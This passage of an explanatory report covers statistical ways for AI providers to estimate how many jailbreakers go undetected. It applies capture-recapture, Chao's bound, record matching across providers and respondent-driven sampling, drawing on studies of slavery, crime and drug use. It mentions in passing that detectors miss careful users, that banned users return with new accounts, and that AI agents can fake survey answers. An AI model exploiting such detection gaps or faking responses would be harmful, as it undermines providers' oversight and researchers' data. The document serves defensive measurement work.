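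The critics also simulated data from a model with every three-way term, in which only 648 victims were unseen. None of the 10,000 intervals from Silverman's method contained the true number. This shows that the method can fail badly, but not that it did so in the UK, because the UK data barely constrained the model used for the simulation. That model's interval for the number of unseen victims ran from 7 to 61,629.

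Vincent, Bales and colleagues defended the method in *Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation* (2020). Bales had published a version of the UK estimate with Silverman. The critics responded in *Whitehead et al. Response to “Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation”* (2020). According to their reply, the defenders argued that the method was widely accepted, that the objection to selecting terms would rule out statistical modelling in general, and that the simulation should have set the four pairs missing from Silverman's model to have no effect. The critics answered that nobody knows in advance whether those pairs have an effect, so the method should work either way.

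Silverman and two colleagues later partly addressed the first objection with a bootstrap, described in the reply, that repeats the choice of terms on resampled data. It gave an interval of 9,300 to 14,300. In one simulated example, such intervals contained the true number 90% of the time, compared with 61.4% for uncorrected ones. The critics accepted that the method was more promising than they had expected, but pointed out that it did not address the three-way terms.

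Silverman (2019), in *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery*, also found that a small proportion of possible models produced rather different estimates, and that other fitting methods might select one of those models. Binette and Steorts found that slightly changing the threshold for including a term could widen the UK interval from about 10,000–15,000 to 10,000–30,000.

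Binette and Steorts also tested the models on totals that were already known. For example, local authorities had listed 94 of the UK's potential victims, and 40 of these were also on other lists. They treated the 94 as a whole population and estimated its size from how the other lists overlapped among the 40. They repeated this with 11 lists from three countries. Depending on the model, between 60% and 90% of the intervals contained the true total, and the typical estimate was too low.

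The researchers found these results encouraging, but everyone in the test was on at least one official list. The test therefore can't show how well the models count people who avoid all the lists, who are the group that matters most for jailbreaking.

The disagreement affected policy. In March 2020, the Office for National Statistics recommended against repeating the method, and its *Modern slavery in the UK* (2020) says that no suitable method was available for accurately counting victims. Silverman (2020), in *Understanding the nature of modern slavery in the UK*, agreed that repeating the exercise probably wouldn't give a meaningful comparison, partly because the Act had probably changed how victims came to appear in the data. Silverman still thought the original figure was likely to be conservative.

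Five years later, the advice changed again. The Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner's *Modern Slavery Prevalence Estimation in the UK* (2025) lists five estimates for the UK, ranging from 8,300 to 136,000, and attributes the differences to definitions as well as methods. It recommends multiple systems estimation as the cheapest and least biased way to estimate the total. The review came from the Rights Lab at the University of Nottingham, where Silverman had worked on the method, so it isn't an independent assessment of the dispute.

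The critics were right about the original interval, and the defenders' bootstrap is an improvement. But nobody has shown that the three-way terms are small, and two reasonable models gave totals that differed by a factor of two. Providers who use this method to count jailbreakers should expect at least as much disagreement between models, and should publish the results from every reasonable model.

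They should also keep duplicate reports. The Commissioner's review recommends that the Home Office stop merging multiple referrals of the same person into one record, because merging erases the overlap the method depends on. An industry database of jailbreakers that kept only one entry per person would have the same problem.

Whitehead and colleagues suggested tracking the number of known victims instead of estimating the total, and allowing for any known changes in detection. For jailbreaking, a count of confirmed cases would have the same weakness as ban totals, because both depend on the provider's detector.

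### Allowing for limited dependence

An analyst can state how strong the dependence between lists might plausibly be, rather than assume independence, and report every total consistent with that range. Sun and colleagues developed intervals of this kind, which also allow for chance, and applied them to three surveys of people who inject drugs in Brussels. The analyst sets limits on the odds ratio between pairs of lists or on the highest-order term in a log-linear model.

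If the odds ratio between the invented providers' lists is between 0.5 and 2, the total is between 1,300 and 3,400. Allowing for chance as well widens the range to roughly 1,100 to 4,500. Longer lists would reduce the uncertainty due to chance, but the rest could be narrowed only by knowing more about how the lists depend on each other.

The limits need evidence too. If the providers had removed all tip-offs, and most people used both services, the main remaining problem would probably be that both detectors are more likely to catch careless people. The odds ratio would then be at least 1, so the independence estimate of 2,000 would be a minimum, apart from sampling error. The providers might find it much harder to justify a maximum.

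Test attackers could provide some of the evidence. If 200 red-teamers each attacked both services, the providers would know how many testers neither had caught, and could calculate the odds ratio without assuming anything. The ratio would show whether the two detectors tended to miss the same attacks. The test wouldn't measure specialisation, because the organisers would have told the testers which services to attack.

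### A test with a known answer

Theodoro tested capture-recapture where the true total was known, by estimating how many actions of AI agents, such as editing a record or sending a message, were missing from every log. In the main experiment, a test rig replayed recorded agent sessions and a separate ledger counted every action. Three other sources recorded some of the actions. Two were logs that passed through relays, and the third was the final state of the system, which doesn't show actions that an agent later undid or overwrote.

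In each run, Theodoro shut down both relays for 15 to 45 seconds. On average, 6.8% of the actions were missing from all three sources. The 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of the 277 runs analysed, and the estimate was typically off by about 4 actions out of more than 300.

Theodoro planned 300 runs but excluded 23 because of technical faults, mostly the laptop going to sleep or running on battery. If these count as failures, the success rate is 269 out of 300, just under the study's target of 90%.

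The method worked because it used the final state of the system as well as the two logs. With the logs alone, the interval contained the true count in 10 of the 277 runs, and the estimate was 54 actions too low on average. Each outage had removed many of the same actions from both logs, so their overlap was little help in estimating how many actions were missing from both. Two providers with similar detectors could have the same problem. A list from a different kind of source, such as researchers who interview jailbreakers, might help more than a list from a third provider.

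In earlier experiments, Theodoro simulated faults in otherwise complete logs. When records were matched exactly and losses were random, about 95% of the intervals contained the true count. With the faults, considerably fewer did.

| Simulated fault | Intervals containing the true count |
|---|---|
| Matching records by what an action did instead of by an exact ID | 89% in one environment, 40% in another |
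| A tool that performed many actions but left only one entry in the logs | 76% |
| Losing records in blocks of 12 consecutive actions | 56% |
| Losing records 20% more often for actions that the final state couldn't show | 19% |

These failures were not visible in the estimates. In the last case, the intervals were barely wider than before, although four in five were wrong. Theodoro concludes that people have to examine how the logs work to check whether the conditions hold, because they can't tell from the estimate.

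Similar faults could easily affect lists of jailbreakers. Providers might miss careful users slightly more often, and those users might also avoid researchers. Investigators who infiltrate a private group might identify all its members at once, which is like losing or recording actions in blocks. Theodoro found that a wider interval, based on how much results varied between sessions, largely solved that problem. It would be reasonable to try the same with groups of jailbreakers.

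Theodoro also tried intervals that allowed for limited dependence. Those that allowed an odds ratio of up to 1.5 contained the true count in 271 of the 277 runs and were about a quarter wider than the originals. This evidence is only suggestive, since Theodoro chose the limits after seeing the results.

The study has one author and used one test rig, and it counts events rather than people. Nobody in the main experiment was trying to hide. The share of unseen actions was also small, which makes the total much easier to estimate. By Binette and Steorts' formula, a method that finds only half of the unseen actions underestimates the total by about 3% when 6.8% of all actions are unseen, but by 35% when 70% are. Good results on the rig therefore don't imply that the method would work for a population of jailbreakers who are mostly unknown.

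### Matching people across providers

To count the overlap, providers need to know when two accounts belong to the same actor. They could compare email addresses, phone numbers, payment cards or device details. People who expect to be banned may use different details each time, so providers will miss some matches. If they find only 30 of the 50 people who are on both invented lists, the estimate rises from 2,000 to 3,333.

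Looser matching creates the opposite error by counting different people as one. Two strangers may share an internet address because they use the same virtual private network, or send the same prompt because they copied it from the same Discord server. If the providers match 50 such pairs by mistake, the overlap becomes 100 and the estimate falls to 1,000. Matching by prompt would be especially risky because different records can look alike, as in Theodoro's simulations.

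The providers could measure their matching errors by asking testers to open accounts with both services, using the methods banned users use to return. If the matching system links 60% of the testers' accounts and makes no false matches, the providers can divide the 30 matches by 0.6 to recover the true overlap of 50. If real jailbreakers are harder to match than testers, as they may be, the corrected estimate of the number of jailbreakers would still be too high.

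Providers also need a way to compare customers' details without sharing them. One option is hashing, which converts each email address or phone number into a string of characters. The same input always gives the same string, so providers can compare the strings instead. They first have to agree on a standard format for the details, because a single extra space changes the string completely.

Simple hashing offers limited privacy because there are few enough phone numbers that someone could hash them all and look up which number produced each string. Adding a secret key prevents outsiders from doing this, but anyone who has the key still can. The providers could give the key to a trusted third party, or use a method that doesn't require a shared key.

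Private set intersection is such a method. In one version, each provider scrambles its hashed identifiers with a secret number and sends them to the other, which scrambles them again with its own number. The order of scrambling doesn't affect the result, so an identifier on both lists becomes the same doubly scrambled value. Neither provider can read the other's remaining entries. If one provider shuffles the values before returning them, the other learns how many match but not which ones.

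The two-list formula needs only the number of matches. For three lists, the providers need the number of people in each of the seven combinations of lists, which requires a more complex version of private set intersection. They would also have to agree beforehand on what counts as a jailbreak, cover the same dates, combine each actor's accounts within each list, and record how they found each case. Private set intersection only protects the data during the comparison, so it can't match a person who used unrelated email addresses with different providers.

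Technology companies already share some information about abuse. Lantern, a programme that the Tech Coalition launched in 2023, lets companies exchange details, such as email addresses and usernames, of accounts that broke their child-safety rules. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, announced an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities in advanced AI. An arrangement like Lantern could supply the identifiers needed to match jailbreakers across companies' lists, and the Forum already includes several of the relevant providers.

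However, sharing information to catch more jailbreakers also makes the lists less independent. Whitehead and colleagues warned of the same problem with agencies that look for victims of slavery, which will naturally start to collaborate once they notice gaps in their lists. Providers could still both estimate the total and share information if they compared the cases each had found on its own before exchanging any names.

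## Estimating the unseen from repeat sightings in one list

A provider with only one list of jailbreakers can still estimate how many it has missed by looking at how often the same actors reappear. As with species in the insect survey, if it has caught most of the jailbreakers on its list only once, there are probably many more it has never caught. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (2026) traces this kind of question to the naturalist Alexander Corbet, who spent two years trapping butterflies in British Malaya in the early 1940s and then asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he would find on a return trip.

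### Chao's lower bound

Let *f*₁ be the number of actors the provider saw exactly once in a period, and *f*₂ the number it saw exactly twice. Chao's estimate of the number it never saw is

unseen = *f*₁² / (2 × *f*₂).

This formula gave 60 undiscovered techniques for the invented red team. Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao’s inequality*, trace it to an inequality that Chao derived in 1987 to find a lower bound for population size.

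The reasoning starts from the Poisson distribution, which describes how often something happens when there are many independent occasions, each with a small chance. If the provider sees each actor λ times a year on average, the chances of seeing a given actor zero, one or two times are

e^(−λ), λe^(−λ) and λ²e^(−λ)/2.

For any λ, the square of the probability of one sighting is twice the product of the probabilities of zero and two sightings. The same relation should hold roughly for the numbers of actors, so *f*₁² = 2 × unseen × *f*₂, where *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the numbers of actors seen once and twice. The provider can therefore estimate the number of unseen actors without knowing how visible the actors are.

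Suppose there are 2,000 jailbreakers and the provider catches each of them 0.5 times a year on average. In a year, it should catch about 607 once, 152 twice and 29 more often, and miss 1,213. The formula estimates the number missed as 607² / (2 × 152), or 1,212, which is correct apart from rounding.

This result can still hold when an actor's visibility varies from week to week. Van der Heijden, Cruyff and van Houwelingen (2003) explain in *Estimating the Size of a Criminal Population from Police Records* that the Poisson distribution still applies as long as the changes are unrelated to whether the person has been caught before.

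If some actors are more visible than others, the formula gives a minimum for the number unseen. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the square of the average of λe^(−λ) can't exceed the average of e^(−λ) times the average of λ²e^(−λ). So *f*₁² is at most 2 × unseen × *f*₂, and the true number of unseen actors is at least *f*₁² / (2 × *f*₂), apart from sampling error.

The gap can be large. If, on average, the provider catches each of the 500 careless jailbreakers from the two-list example once a year and each of the 4,500 careful ones once every 20 years, in one year it should catch about 398 people once and 97 twice. The formula then gives about 815 unseen people, when there are really 4,464.

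### Two alternatives

The zero-truncated Poisson method finds the λ that best fits the sighting counts of everyone on the list, allowing for the fact that people seen zero times are missing from it. It then divides the number of people on the list by 1 − e^(−λ), the chance of being seen at least once. Zelterman's estimator does the same division but sets λ to 2*f*₂/*f*₁. This λ doesn't depend on how often the provider saw its most visible people, who probably have the least in common with the people it never saw.

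*A covariate adjustment for zero-truncated approaches* (Böhning and van der Heijden, 2009) compares the three methods using data on methamphetamine users who contacted treatment institutions in Bangkok in 2001. Of the 3,346 people listed, 3,114 made contact once, 163 twice and 69 more often.

| Method | Estimated users | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-truncated Poisson | 15,325 | 13,989–16,661 |
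| Chao | 33,091 | 28,058–38,124 |
| Zelterman | 33,664 | 28,520–38,808 |

The first estimate is less than half the others because of the 69 most frequent visitors, who make up 2% of the list. Including them raises the fitted λ from 0.10 to 0.25, which makes everyone else seem easier to see than they are. Böhning and van der Heijden prefer Zelterman's estimate here because drug users probably differ in how often they seek treatment. The first method has the narrowest interval only because it assumes that all users seek treatment at the same rate.

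### A minimum for people who post jailbreaks

Shen and colleagues' data on public posts allow a rough calculation of this kind for jailbreaking. They found 803 accounts that had posted jailbreak prompts, 632 of them only once. They did not estimate how many accounts they had missed, so the calculation below is new.

Shen and colleagues don't report how many accounts posted exactly twice (*f*₂), but it can't be more than the 171 that posted more than once. Because *f*₂ is in the denominator, using 171 gives the smallest possible estimate, which is 632² / (2 × 171), or about 1,168 unseen accounts and 1,971 in all.

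The real *f*₂ is probably much lower, because the 171 accounts averaged roughly four jailbreak prompts each. They probably include most or all of the 28 accounts that kept posting for over 100 days, which averaged nine each.

| Accounts that posted exactly twice | Unseen | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 171 (the maximum) | 1,168 | 1,971 |
| 143 (if none of the 28 long-term accounts did) | 1,397 | 2,200 |
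| 100 (an illustration) | 1,997 | 2,800 |

An unseen account here is one that could have posted a jailbreak in the subreddits, Discord servers and prompt-sharing websites that the researchers searched, but did not during the study. The total leaves out people who would never post, such as those who only copy prompts, and people who share prompts only on unlisted servers. These groups could easily be much larger than the group the total covers.

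Even for people who might post, 1,971 is a minimum only if posting once doesn't make someone less likely to post again. Some people may have posted one prompt, received no reply and lost interest. Others may have used one account on Reddit and another on Discord. Both behaviors would increase the number of accounts seen only once and make the estimate too high.

### Gun owners, drunk drivers and cannabis growers

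Criminologists have used similar methods since at least 1981, when *Estimating the Number of Criminals* (Greene and Stollmack) fitted three models based on the Poisson distribution to arrest histories. *A Capture–Recapture Model to Estimate the Size of Criminal Populations* (Bouchard, 2007) applied Zelterman's estimator to cannabis growers in Quebec and estimated that about 45,000 were at risk of arrest.

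Van der Heijden and colleagues used data from the five Dutch police regions that kept the best records to count how many times police had caught each person with an illegal gun or driving drunk.

| | Illegal gun owners, 1998–1999 | Drunk drivers, 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Caught once | 2,561 | 8,877 |
| Caught twice | 72 | 481 |
| Caught more often | 5 | 61 |
| Estimated total if everyone is equally visible | 44,201 | 78,710 |
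| Estimated total allowing for personal details | 62,722 | 113,771 |
| 95% interval for the second estimate | 43,973–81,471 | 99,857–127,685 |

The second estimate uses a zero-truncated Poisson model in which λ depends on a person's age, sex, region and criminal record. If someone on the list had an estimated 25% chance of being caught, that person stands for four people, three of whom the police missed. A provider could do the same with an account's age, country and payment plan.

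The personal details raised both estimates because they accounted for some of the differences in visibility. For drunk drivers, a statistical test found further differences that the details didn't explain, so van der Heijden and colleagues treat 113,771 as a minimum. The test found no evidence of such differences among gun owners, though only 77 of them had been caught more than once.

The method suits drunk driving fairly well because police caught most offenders by stopping every passing driver. Providers' detectors work more like the way police find guns, since both depend on suspects doing something that reveals them.

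The estimate by Van der Heijden and colleagues leaves out anyone whose gun is safely buried at home, because the police have no chance of catching that person. The researchers argue that this hardly matters, because a gun hidden that well poses no threat. That argument doesn't work for jailbreaking, since someone whom a provider has no chance of catching can still use a model's answers to cause harm.

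### Unreported offenders on Snapchat

Snap has a related problem because many Snapchat users who receive abusive messages never report them. In *A Stochastic Model for Estimating the Number of Offenders and Targets*, Pihur (2022) tries to estimate the number of unreported offenders from how often users report the others.

The model makes two assumptions. The first is that the number of targets per offender follows a power law, so the share of offenders with *n* targets is proportional to *n*^(−*s*), up to some maximum. Most offenders then have one or two targets and a few have very many. The second is that each target independently reports the offender with probability *p*. An offender with *n* targets therefore escapes all reports with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Pihur finds the values of *s*, *p* and the maximum that best fit the observed reports, uses them to calculate the share of offenders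 who escape, and then estimates

all offenders = reported offenders / (1 − share who escape).

Suppose, for simplicity, that 90% of offenders have one target, 10% have ten, and each target has a 10% chance of reporting. About 10% of the first group and 65% of the second will be reported at least once, so about 15.5% of all offenders will be. If Snapchat has reports on 1,000 offenders, there are about 6,450 offenders in total, with about 12,250 targets.

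Pihur tested the model by simulation, with ten runs for each combination of settings. The estimates were close to the true totals except when only 1% of targets reported, when they varied considerably. The simulated offenders followed the power law that the model assumes, so the test couldn't show whether real offenders do. Pihur argues that they plausibly do, because people who have already offended are more likely to find new targets, and because real reports closely follow a power law. But Pihur acknowledges that this evidence is consistent with the assumption and doesn't prove it. Pihur doesn't estimate the real number of offenders.

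A jailbreak usually has no target who could report it, but a provider could adapt the model by replacing targets with attempts and reports with detector flags. The provider could then measure *p* by planting test attacks instead of inferring it from the same data as the other quantities. The independence assumption would still be a problem, because a detector that misses one of an actor's attempts will often miss the next for the same reason. More actors would therefore go undetected than the model predicts, and the estimate would be too low.

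### How bans distort the counts

These methods require that people can still be observed after the first sighting, but providers often ban the jailbreakers they catch. A banned jailbreaker who stays away can't be seen again, and one who returns with a new account looks like a different person.

The earlier example has 2,000 jailbreakers whom the provider catches 0.5 times a year on average. Suppose it bans half of them whenever it catches them and takes no action against the rest. The table applies Chao's formula to the expected counts.

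| | Seen once | Seen twice | Seen more often | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bans | 607 | 152 | 29 | 2,000 |
| Banned actors stay away | 697 | 76 | 14 | About 4,000 |
| Banned actors return at once with new accounts | 803 | 76 | 14 | About 5,100 |

If the provider banned everyone at the first sighting, *f*₂ would be zero and the formula would give no estimate. If it banned half but could link every new account to its owner, the third row would match the first.

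Other errors also change the balance between single and repeat sightings.

| Source of error | Effect on the estimate | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Actors become more careful after a warning | Too high | Use sightings from before the warning |
| People try once and lose interest | Too high | Allow for extra single sightings |
| Staff watch known offenders more closely | Too low | Count only what routine detection finds |
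| Staff record one incident twice | Too low | Remove duplicate entries |
| Actors make many attempts in one evening | Too low | Count the weeks in which each actor appears, not the attempts |
| The provider mistakes two people for one | Too low | Require stronger evidence before linking accounts |

A provider can partly correct for bans by estimating λ only from people it saw at least twice. For a Poisson distribution, λ is three times the ratio of people seen exactly three times to people seen exactly twice. In both rows with bans, λ comes out at about 0.5, which implies that the provider sees about 39% of jailbreakers in a year. Dividing the number of people on the list by 39% gives about 2,000 if banned actors stay away and 2,300 if they return, which is much closer to the truth.

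This correction needs a lot of data. Only about 13 people in the example were seen exactly three times. If that number happened to be nine, the estimate for the second row would rise from 2,000 to about 2,600, and if it were 17, the estimate would fall to about 1,600. The people seen repeatedly are also likely to be the careless ones, so the corrected estimate may be too low.

One-inflated models make a similar correction by adding a term for extra single sightings. *singleRcapture* (Chlebicki and Beręsewicz, 2024) applies one to 1,880 undocumented migrants who appeared in police records in four Dutch cities in 1995. Of these, 1,645 appeared only once. A zero-truncated Poisson model that used the migrants' sex, age and nationality gave an estimated total of 12,690. The one-inflated model fitted the data better and gave 6,700, with an interval of 5,001 to 11,416. It was also less sensitive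 to individual records, since removing one person changed its estimate by at most 457, compared with up to 4,236 for the first model.

Chlebicki and Beręsewicz chose the one-inflated model because arrest could lead to detention or deportation. But Böhning and van der Heijden note that the data cover migrants whom the police could not effectively expel, and who could therefore be caught again. They were more concerned about hidden differences in how visible the migrants were, and their version of Zelterman's estimator gave 16,129. Estimates from the same records therefore differ by a factor of 2.4, depending on which problem the analyst tries to correct.

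The number of single sightings doesn't show which problem is more serious. A list will contain more of them than a single Poisson distribution predicts if people disappear after the first sighting, but also if a few people are easy to see and most are hard to see. The usual formulas overestimate the number of unseen people in the first case and underestimate it in the second.

The choice of one-inflated model also affects the estimate. In *Semiparametric empirical likelihood inference for abundance from one-inflated capture–recapture data*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) analysed 274 women from the Bangkok methamphetamine data, 261 of whom had contacted treatment institutions once. They estimated 2,725 users without a term for extra single contacts, and 295 or 554 with one, depending on the model.

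The lower figure comes from assuming that some users were certain to make exactly one contact, and the higher one from assuming that some users stopped after their first contact but might never have made even that one. The second assumption fits bans better, because a provider has to catch an actor before banning them. The higher estimate has a wide interval, from 340 to 1,442, because only 13 of the women made contact more than once.

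A provider may be able to avoid much of the problem by running a new detector on logs from before it introduced that detector. It could count how many weeks each actor appears in, and the new detector's bans couldn't have affected those counts. Bans based on the old detector would still be a problem, so the best logs would come from a period with little enforcement.

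## Reaching private groups through personal contacts

Providers can't count people who never appear in their records, but friends, colleagues or other jailbreakers may know some of them. Researchers can use these relationships through respondent-driven sampling, in which members of a hidden group recruit other members into a study. They can also use the network scale-up method, which involves asking ordinary people how many members of the group they know.

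### Members recruit members

For *Summon a Demon and Bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who deliberately made language models misbehave. They began with the most active participants in online discussions and asked each interviewee to suggest others. This method, called snowball sampling, suited their aim of learning how and why people attack models, but it can't show what share of jailbreakers do any particular thing, because nobody knows how likely each person was to end up in the sample.

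Respondent-driven sampling, which the sociologist Douglas Heckathorn proposed in 1997, adds rules that make those chances easier to estimate:

1. Researchers choose a few members of the group, called seeds, then interview and pay them.
2. Each seed gets a small number of coupons, usually three, to pass to other members. The limit keeps any one person from recruiting a large part of the sample.
3. Researchers interview everyone who brings back a coupon, pay both the recruit and the recruiter, and give the recruit coupons too. The seeds' recruits form the first wave, the people they recruit form the next, and so on.
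4. Each participant says how many other members they know, and researchers use the answers to weight the results.

After several waves, the sample should depend much less on which seeds the researchers chose. It will still contain too many well-connected people. Someone who knows 20 members has about four times as many chances of receiving a coupon as someone who knows five, so each participant gets a weight of one divided by their number of contacts. The estimator that Volz and Heckathorn published in 2008 is

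share with a trait = Σ(*y*ᵢ / *d*ᵢ) / Σ(1 / *d*ᵢ),

where *d*ᵢ is the number of members that participant *i* knows, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if the participant has the trait and 0 otherwise.

Suppose researchers recruit 100 jailbreakers and want to know what share ever post jailbreaks in public. Forty of them know 20 members each, and 30 of these 40 post in public. The other 60 know five members each, and 15 of these 60 post in public. The unweighted share is 45%. Weighting each person by one divided by the number of members they know gives (30/20 + 15/5) / (40/20 + 60/5) = 4.5/14, or 32%. The unweighted share is higher because members who know more people are both easier to recruit and more likely to post.

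A figure like this would help researchers judge how much public posts leave out, but it doesn't give the size of the group. The figure would be 32% whether the group had 500 members or 50,000. To estimate the group's size, researchers need more information, such as how many members a provider has banned or how often participants name each other as contacts.

### How accurate the shares are

Goel and Salganik (2010), in *Assessing respondent-driven sampling*, tested the method on 85 real networks whose members' traits were known. One linked 4,430 people in Colorado Springs, many of them sex workers or people who injected drugs, and the other 84 were friendship networks in American schools. The researchers simulated recruitment 10,000 times in each network, with ten seeds and a sample of 500.

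The estimates were correct on average, but they varied far more than those from random samples. The usual measure of this is the design effect, the variance of an estimate divided by the variance expected from a simple random sample of the same size. The median design effect was 11.0 in Colorado Springs and 5.9 in the schools, while 91 earlier studies had all assumed less than 2.5 when choosing their sample sizes. If 500 randomly chosen jailbreakers had produced the invented 32%, the 95% interval would run from about 28% to 36%. With a design effect of 11, it would run from about 18% to 46%.

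Researchers using the standard method for calculating intervals wouldn't have noticed the problem. Its 95% intervals typically contained the true share only 52% of the time in Colorado Springs and 62% in the schools. Goel and Salganik's simulations also favoured the method, since participants recruited contacts at random, reported their number of contacts accurately and never declined to take part.

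*Smartphone-based Respondent Driven Sampling (RDS)* (Sosenko and Bramley, 2022) cites a more recent evaluation, from 2017, that suggests smaller design effects, similar to those of other complex surveys. Part of the difference may be because Goel and Salganik let people join the simulated sample more than once, which real studies don't allow.

Real participants don't recruit at random, however, and a field test in Uganda shows what can happen as a result. In *Evaluation of Respondent-Driven Sampling*, McCreesh, Frost and colleagues (2012) chose a population that wasn't hidden so that they could check their results. Another study already surveyed these 2,402 male heads of household in 25 villages every year. Starting from ten seeds, the researchers recruited 927 of the men in 54 days. The incentives were soap, salt or school books worth about a dollar.

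The sample resembled the population in most respects, but it had too few young men and too few well-off men. Men under 30 made up 22% of the population and 14% of the sample. The best-off group made up 26% of the population and 18% of the sample, and the Volz-Heckathorn weights lowered the sample figure to 17%, further from the truth. Depending on the estimator and the sample size, only 31% to 37% of the weighted estimates were closer to the truth than the unweighted ones, and 50% to 74% of the 95% intervals contained the true value.

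The weights failed because the gaps had little to do with how many people the men knew. In follow-up interviews, villagers said that some older men didn't think of young, unmarried men as heads of household, and that the rewards meant less to wealthier people. A study of jailbreakers could easily run into a similar problem if researchers count anyone who gets past a refusal, but members think of a jailbreaker as someone who writes original prompts. Members would then give few coupons to people who only copy prompts.

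The number of contacts may also have been wrong, since recruiters had named only 30% of their recruits as contacts at the first interview. Counting contacts would be even harder on a Discord server, where a member might recognise hundreds of usernames but talk to four people. McCreesh and colleagues asked each participant about men he knew, who also knew him, and whom he had seen in the past week. A comparable question for jailbreakers might be how many members they had exchanged private messages with in the past month.

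### Estimating size from coded contacts

Khan, Lee and Dombrowski (2017), in *One-step Estimation of Networked Population Size with Anonymity*, propose a way to estimate a group's size from the same interviews. Each participant describes up to a fixed number of other members, leaving out the person who recruited them and the people they recruited. The researchers then check how many of those members are in the sample themselves. This is a form of overlap estimation in which the sample is one list and the people whom participants describe are the other:

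size = participants × different people described / people described who are also participants.

If 500 participants describe 3,000 different people, and 150 of those people are also participants, the estimate is 500 × 3,000 / 150, or 10,000.

To avoid collecting names, the researchers ask for a code based on each person's phone number. Each digit becomes two binary digits, one for whether it is odd or even and one for whether it is below five. A person's own code matches the code a friend gives for them. Seven digits produce 16,384 possible codes, so each code fits about 610 phone numbers on average, and nobody can trace a code to a single number. Khan and colleagues report that two earlier studies in New York used a version of this approach, one with sexually exploited children and the other with methamphetamine users.

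Because different people can share a code, some matches will be false. With the 3,125 possible codes that Khan and colleagues used in most of their simulations, about 421 of the 2,850 nonparticipants in the example would match a participant by chance. This would raise the number of matches from 150 to 571 and lower the estimate to about 2,600. With 16,384 codes, about 86 matches would be false and the estimate would be about 6,400. The method therefore subtracts the expected number of false matches. It also estimates how many different people the codes represent, since two people who share a code would otherwise be counted as one.

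The subtraction works poorly when a group is large. If the group had 50,000 members, the same interviews would produce only about 30 true matches and 439 false ones, give or take about 19. After subtracting 439, researchers might be left with 50 matches or 10, which would put the group at 30,000 or 150,000 members. They could also get a negative number. Khan and colleagues try to avoid this by repeating the calculation on parts of the sample.

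Their simulations show the same pattern. For networks of up to 12,500 people, the coded version overestimated the size by 10% to 15%. For networks above 25,000, the estimates varied enormously, even with a sample of 1,000. All the simulated networks were of one type, in which a few people have very many contacts, and the researchers didn't test how tight clusters of friends would affect the estimates.

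Clusters probably matter for private jailbreak groups. Participants recruit their friends and also describe their friends, so the people they describe may be more likely than other members to be participants. If they were twice as likely, the invented sample would contain 300 matches, and the estimate would be 5,000 instead of 10,000.

### What goes wrong in invitation-only groups

Members of a private server may know each other only by username, so researchers would have to build the code from usernames instead of phone numbers. That would work within one server if everyone kept the same name. But if a participant gave one name and friends knew them by another, researchers would miss the match. Missing half of the 150 matches would double the estimate to 20,000. Researchers could reduce the error by asking participants for every name they use in these groups and coding each one.

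Some participants will also be fake. Anyone who can pass as a jailbreaker can make money from a coupon, including a real jailbreaker who returns with a new account. Sosenko and Bramley used text messages to recruit Polish migrants in the English town of Luton, paying £10 for taking part and £5 for each recruit. Their system received messages from 422 phone numbers, and 102 of these showed suspicious activity. On 80 of them, someone sent a valid code and later tried another. On the other 22, no one ever sent a valid code.

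Open online surveys can have much worse problems with fraud. *Flagged for Fraud* describes a survey of American adults with ovarian cancer that drew 576 responses within seven hours of appearing on social media. In 271 of them, the respondent claimed to be eligible for the study. The researchers investigated those 271 and judged 94.5% fraudulent and the other 5.5% suspicious. Coupons offer some protection because a stranger needs an invitation, but they don't stop participants from selling their coupons or using them to take the survey again. Participants may not even have to fill in the extra questionnaires themselves, since *Safeguarding Online Research in Eating Disorders Against Fraud* warns that AI agents can give survey responses that are hard to tell from a person's. Jailbreakers would presumably have little trouble getting an AI model to do this.

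Fake participants inflate the size estimate if they make up their contacts. Suppose the group really has 10,000 members, and 100 of the 500 participants are fake. The 400 real participants describe 2,400 contacts, 96 of whom are in the sample, and the fake ones describe 600 contacts who don't exist. The formula gives 500 × 3,000 / 96, or about 15,600.

The usual fraud checks don't suit people who are hiding. Sosenko and Bramley required a phone number and a location reading, which many jailbreakers would refuse to give. *Potential and Challenges in Collecting Social and Behavioral Data*, an online study of teenagers and alcohol, found that suspicious participants often had new Facebook accounts with no friends or content. A careful jailbreaker's account might look the same, so a check that removes fraudsters could also remove the people whom other methods miss.

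A study of e-cigarette users in Rio de Janeiro gives a better idea of what to expect, because Brazil bans the sale of e-cigarettes and the researchers recruited online. *Implementation of Web-Based Respondent-Driven Sampling* (Bertoni, Szklo and Bastos, 2026) reports 508 attempts to take part. The researchers rejected 156 as ineligible or duplicates, and another 22 people didn't finish, which left 330 participants. Five of the 12 seeds recruited nobody. Recruitment was slow until the researchers doubled the payment to about $4. The study took nine months, and the membership of a jailbreak group could change considerably in that time.

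Bertoni and colleagues also note that the method can't reach people who have no contacts in the group, because no one can give them a coupon. It also misses entire groups that no seed's contacts belong to. Suppose there are ten private servers with 500 members each, no one belongs to two of them, and another 2,000 people jailbreak alone. If the seeds come from four of the servers, even a perfect estimate would cover only 2,000 of the 7,000 people. Researchers could look for seeds in more places, but someone would have to tell them about the other servers, and adding seeds would not lead them to the people who jailbreak alone.

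Respondent-driven sampling therefore seems most useful for describing groups in which researchers can already reach some members. Nobody seems to have tried it with jailbreakers. A study could begin with people who post publicly, as Inie and colleagues did, and see whether the recruitment coupons reached people who don't. If all the recruits in ten waves also posted publicly, that would probably mean that the private groups are separate from the public ones or that their members are unwilling to take part.

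### Paying and contacting people who may be breaking rules

Jailbreaking usually breaks a provider's terms of service, and what someone does with the answers may be illegal. Referral offers potential participants some protection because, as *Conducting Respondent-Driven Sampling with Ethnic Minority Populations* explains, researchers don't know who they are until they choose to respond. Researchers who joined a private server under false names and listed its members would be identifying people without their consent.

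However, the invitation comes from a friend who earns money if the person accepts. Larger payments bring in more recruits, but they also attract more fraud and put more pressure on people who would rather stay hidden. Researchers have debated these problems for years. *Diagnostics for Respondent-driven Sampling* (2012), for example, cites a 2008 article cautioning about the ethics of using the method with people who inject drugs.

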